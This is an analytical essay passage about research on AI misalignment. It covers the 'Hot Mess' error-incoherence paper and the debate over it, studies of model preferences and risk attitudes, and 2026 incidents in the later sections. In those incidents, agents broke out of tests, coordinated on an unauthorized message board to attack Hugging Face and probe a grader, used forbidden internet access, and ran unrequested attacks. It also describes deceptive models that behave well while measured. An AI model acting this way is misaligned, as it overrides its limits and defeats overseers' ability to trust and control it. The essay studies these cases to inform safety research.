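In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested what were then leading reasoning models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family in several sizes. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers per question in nearly every experiment. For GPQA and MMLU, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt each time.

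They then sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them. On every task and for every model, error-incoherence was higher for the questions with longer reasoning or more actions. The different sizes of Qwen3 had almost the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, although the larger ones answered more questions correctly. The disconnection questions had no correct answer in their open-ended form, so bias was undefined, but the answers varied more when the reasoning was longer. Sonnet 4 gave a different response to one such question almost every time.

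This is at least some evidence against a simple picture of a hidden goal. Suppose a goal pushed every step of a task slightly in one direction, by an amount $b$, and each step also had random variance $v$. After $n$ steps, the squared bias would be $n^2b^2$ and the variance $nv$, so

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{v}{v+nb^2}$$

If each step independently adds a bias of $b=0.1$ and a variance of $v=0.09$, the share of squared error due to variance falls from 0.90 after one step to 0.08 after a hundred. Hägele and colleagues found the opposite trend. Real tasks are more complicated than this calculation, which could miss a goal that affected only a few important decisions. But a steady bias in the wrong direction should have made errors more consistent on long tasks.

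Harder questions also take longer, so difficulty might explain the result. One commenter considers the finding almost trivial, because people and models both make more mistakes on difficult tasks while deliberate misbehaviour has no reason to increase, so mistakes must account for a larger share of the error. This goes slightly too far, because mistakes can be consistent too. A model that has learned a false fact will give the same wrong answer every time. But the commenter is right that ordinary difficulty could produce much of the trend without revealing anything about goals.

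Hägele and colleagues tried to control for difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question, split at the median amount of reasoning. Those with more reasoning had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were similarly accurate. On SWE-bench, attempts with more actions showed the same pattern.

This is a much better comparison, but it still doesn't prove that long reasoning makes a model erratic. A question may have one answer that takes a few lines to justify and several others that take a page. Long attempts at that question would then produce more varied answers, whichever model was used. A stronger test would assign the length of reasoning at random. The paper's closest experiment varied reasoning budgets, which are settings that tell a model how much to think. Although the models were less consistent when they happened to reason for longer, larger budgets improved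 accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

### Size, a toy optimizer and averaging

The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on every group of MMLU questions. Their errors also became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest group error-incoherence stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions.

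The paper also includes a survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, first published in 2023. Separate groups of people ranked animals, AI models, famous people and organizations by intelligence and by coherence, and those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. He surveyed only 14 acquaintances, and their coherence rankings differed widely, so the results mainly show what a few researchers associate with the word "coherence".

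Another experiment comes closer to the optimizer model. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to copy an optimizer, which they describe as an attempt to build a mesa-optimizer on purpose. The optimizer's task was to find the lowest point of

$$f(x)=\tfrac12(x-b)^{T}A(x-b)$$

This describes a bowl with its lowest point at $b$. The matrix $A$ makes the bowl 50 times more curved in one direction than in another. A hand-written program took steps of fixed size downhill from many random starting points. The networks learned to predict its steps as strings of digits, the way a language model predicts text. The researchers then let each network take its own steps, so its early mistakes affected its later steps.

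Larger networks got closer to the lowest point and reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. If the same were true of advanced AI, a system that had only partly learned to optimize would more often pursue the right objective unreliably than pursue a wrong one skilfully.

But the experiment leaves out the main reason to expect wrong objectives. All the training data came from an optimizer with one target, so, unlike in the maze with red doors, no other objective fitted the data equally well. A fairer test would train networks on data that fits two different lowest points, then check which one they move toward.

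In the last experiment, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini for each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected from statistics, variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias stayed the same. If squared bias and variance both start at 0.10, averaging ten answers reduces the variance to 0.01 and the error-incoherence from 0.50 to about 0.09.

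Averaging a model's attempts is an easy way to reduce erratic errors, but it doesn't correct a consistently wrong aim. It also requires the ability to try again. An agent that has deleted a database can't average that attempt with better ones, and Hägele and colleagues think errors in the real world will often accumulate for this reason.

### What the word "incoherence" suggested

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI may sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. In an accompanying blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They infer that researchers should worry relatively more about flawed training goals than about restraining a perfect optimizer.

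The forum writer RobertM attacked this reasoning in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He objected mainly to the word "incoherence", which the first version of the paper used without qualification. An incoherent agent, in ordinary English, is confused and ineffective, but under the paper's definition a model that always gives the same stupid answer is perfectly coherent, and one that almost never makes a mistake can be highly incoherent. RobertM asks whether he should feel safe with a model whose variance is one thousandth and whose bias is one millionth. Its error-incoherence is close to 1, but that number describes only its rare failures, and the model could still be extremely good at achieving its goals.

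One author replied that this would be a much better position to be in, because any goal such a model pursued without being trained to would differ between copies of the model and from one moment to the next. The reply is reasonable for mistakes that show up in the tests. But error-incoherence doesn't track whether a model is consistent *within* an attempt. If each of 100 runs picked a different wrong goal at random and pursued it skilfully for a week, the error-incoherence would be high even though all 100 runs were competent optimizers.

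A commenter who defends the paper considers such a system unlikely, because a model that forgets enough between attempts to choose a new goal each time will probably also lose track of its goal during an attempt and act aimlessly. If so, high variance is evidence against the well-known fear that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good intentions do, though the commenter calls this evidence extremely weak.

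RobertM also says that the paper assumes away deceptive systems. One author answered that a deceptive system would fail in a consistent way, so its deception would show up as bias. That holds if the test catches the deception, but a system that behaves well while people are measuring it makes only honest mistakes in the test, and those may vary a lot. Its measured error-incoherence could be close to 1 until it stopped cooperating.

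Other objections concern the theory. The paper argues that language models are "dynamical systems", which follow paths through a huge space of possible states, and that almost no such systems are optimizers. In response, RobertM quotes a text by the model Claude Opus 4.5, which points out that almost no dynamical systems produce grammatical English either, yet language models do, because training doesn't choose systems at random. The author accepts the comparison but says it supports the paper's argument, since developers have to work hard for every useful property. RobertM answers that developers *are* working hard to make models complete long and difficult tasks. In reply, the author makes an important concession. The author expects models to act more like optimizers of the outcomes they were trained to achieve as they improve, and says the paper is only about what the remaining failures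 will look like.

RobertM's reading of the effect of model size is closer to the evidence than the paper's first summary was. He points to further results for Google's Gemma 3 models, where larger models had lower error-incoherence on four of five groups of questions and slightly higher error-incoherence on the hardest group. The author counts two of three settings, the survey and the toy optimizer, in which the more intelligent systems had less consistent errors.

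The authors revised both the paper and the blog post. They now call the measure "error-incoherence", and one of them admitted that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. Another comment included an apology for a hastily written blog post. In the revised post, the authors call the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence", present the effect of length as the most robust finding, and describe the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. In the revised paper's abstract, they still predict that consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal is less likely, which is a stronger claim than experiments on quiz questions and software repairs can support.

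Another reader thinks that the measure lumps together three kinds of failure:

- **Losing the thread.** The model read the relevant instruction, but thousands of words later it no longer affects what the model does.
- **Not looking.** The model could have discovered the danger with one question or one search, and went ahead without it.
- **Choosing wrongly.** The model had the relevant facts in view and still took the harmful action.

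The reader also proposes a way to distinguish these causes of failure. Researchers could repeat the failed attempts with the instruction inserted just before the decision, then with an explicit invitation to ask for more information. Any remaining failures would be due to what the model values. The reader expects most failures to come from the model losing track of the task, especially when the task is long. That is only a prediction, but the test would be more useful to the debate about optimizers than another measurement of variance, because only wrong choices made when the model has the facts suggest an objective that differs from ours.

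### Do models have stable preferences?

Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with a right answer, but other researchers study what models prefer when there isn't one. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose one outcome from each of many pairs, then fitted a utility function to the choices. The function fitted the choices of larger models better, and the researchers concluded that coherent value systems were emerging as models grew.

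This is compatible with the "Hot Mess" results, because a model can give unreliable answers to hard physics questions and steady answers about whether it would prefer a cure for malaria to a new car. But critics doubt that the choices reveal values. A model that is forced to choose will pick an option even if it has no preference, and its answers may depend on the wording or order of the options. The method also can't detect the preferential gaps that Thornley described, because someone with no preference between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album would still have to name one. Even if the preferences are stable, they may belong to the assistant character, which people have trained to have consistent opinions.

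Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, tested whether models' attitudes to risk change when the format, phrasing and order of options are varied. In the basic task, which they repeated 50 times for each question, a model chooses between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The model's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount at which it switches from the gamble to the guaranteed tokens. This should be about 10 for a model that maximizes the expected number of tokens, and lower for one that is risk-averse.

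Newer models came closer to maximizing. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the paper counts as neutral towards risk. The newer models were also more stable. Across repetitions of the same prompt, the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent was 0.030 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.034 for Grok 4.6, 0.002 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but by its own figures Opus 5 was the least stable, since a larger standard deviation means less stability.

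Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models are steadier because they more often choose by calculating expected value. Many of these models applied the same calculation to very different situations, paying surprisingly little attention to what the payoff was or to legal and moral constraints. Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to the situation, and its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to choose. Making models more capable therefore does not automatically make them maximize more.

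These models choose like the expected utility maximizers of the classic argument, but they don't necessarily have goals of their own. A model that maximizes tokens in one prompt and computer chips in the next is applying the same method to whichever payoff the prompt specifies. Mikaelson and colleagues also used only even odds, and they say that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent. If the habit does carry over, it would be dangerous, because an agent that decides by adding up expected gains and losses may count breaking a rule as a small loss and break it whenever the expected gain is larger.

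### Agents outside their limits

In 2026, several agents broke rules during tests and training, and the developers and outside evaluators described what happened. These cases are better evidence than questionnaires, because the agents had real tools. Such behaviour has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have a lasting goal, in which case it should pursue that goal across unrelated tasks and even after its instructions change. It may be over-pursuing its task by using forbidden means to achieve the end it was given, in which case a new task will redirect it. Or it may have made an error that serves none of its ends, in which case a retry or a better-designed test will often remove the behaviour.

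The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July look mostly like error, much of it by the people who set up the tests. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. A harmful software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to break into something, and in these tests the boundary between the exercise and the outside world was in the wrong place. A more careful agent might have noticed that its targets were real. But failing to notice is a different fault from wanting to attack them, and it resembles the failure to look that the "Hot Mess" reader described.

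The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is harder to call an error. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) attributes it to a large group of the company's own agents, which were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation in July. METR published its own brief investigation the same month. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their behaviour was organized, lasted several days and had a purpose that METR could identify. They seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

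Over-pursuit of the task is the best explanation, because the scoring program matters only to an agent trying to do well in the evaluation. The case also bears on Turner's claim about reward. If training has given these agents a general interest in how graders work, they will bring it to every graded task, which would make it a kind of lasting goal. Turner could reply that studying the grader is a habit that earned rewards in training, like tampering with the test in the example above. Researchers could compare the two explanations by telling the agents that nobody will record a score. Agents that care about the score should then lose interest in the scoring program, while agents acting from habit might keep studying it.

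The message board also shows a limit of the "Hot Mess" experiments. Hägele and colleagues sampled each answer separately, so a bad idea in one could not affect another. If agents can read one another's messages, a bad idea that occurs to one agent in a thousand can spread to hundreds. Random variation between attempts then becomes a consistent error shared by the group, and averaging no longer removes it.

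In the September incident that led OpenAI to pause training, the agent used its unauthorized internet access to ask an outside chatbot a question. This too looks like over-pursuit, since asking another AI is a natural way to get help with a hard problem. But it is more worrying during training than it would be in a finished product. If the help had improved the agent's results and OpenAI hadn't noticed, training could have made evading the filter more common.

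The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, through software they relied on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. The test was simulated, so no real system was at risk.

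An attack of this kind takes many coordinated steps, so it can't be random. It was also far from a fixed habit, since Astra did not complete it in about 70% of runs. Over-pursuit again seems the most likely explanation, though a completion rate alone can't rule out a goal that the model acts on only when it has an opportunity. The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% also doesn't prove that the newer model is more willing to break rules, because it may have attempted the attack just as often and succeeded more.

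The same figures show that error-incoherence reveals little about rare but serious acts. Suppose a run scores 1 if the model completes the attack and 0 if it doesn't, with 0 as the intended result. If the attack happens in a share $p$ of runs, the squared bias is $p^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. The error-incoherence is therefore $1-p$, which is 0.71 for Astra and 0.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By this measure, both models' misbehaviour is mostly "incoherent", as is any act that occurs in fewer than half of the runs, however skilful.

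Testers could look for a lasting goal more directly by changing the agent's assignment partway through such an attack. An agent that was over-pursuing its task should stop the attack once it no longer helps. If the agent continued, or returned to the same targets while doing unrelated work, the explanation that its goal came from the assigned task would be much less convincing.
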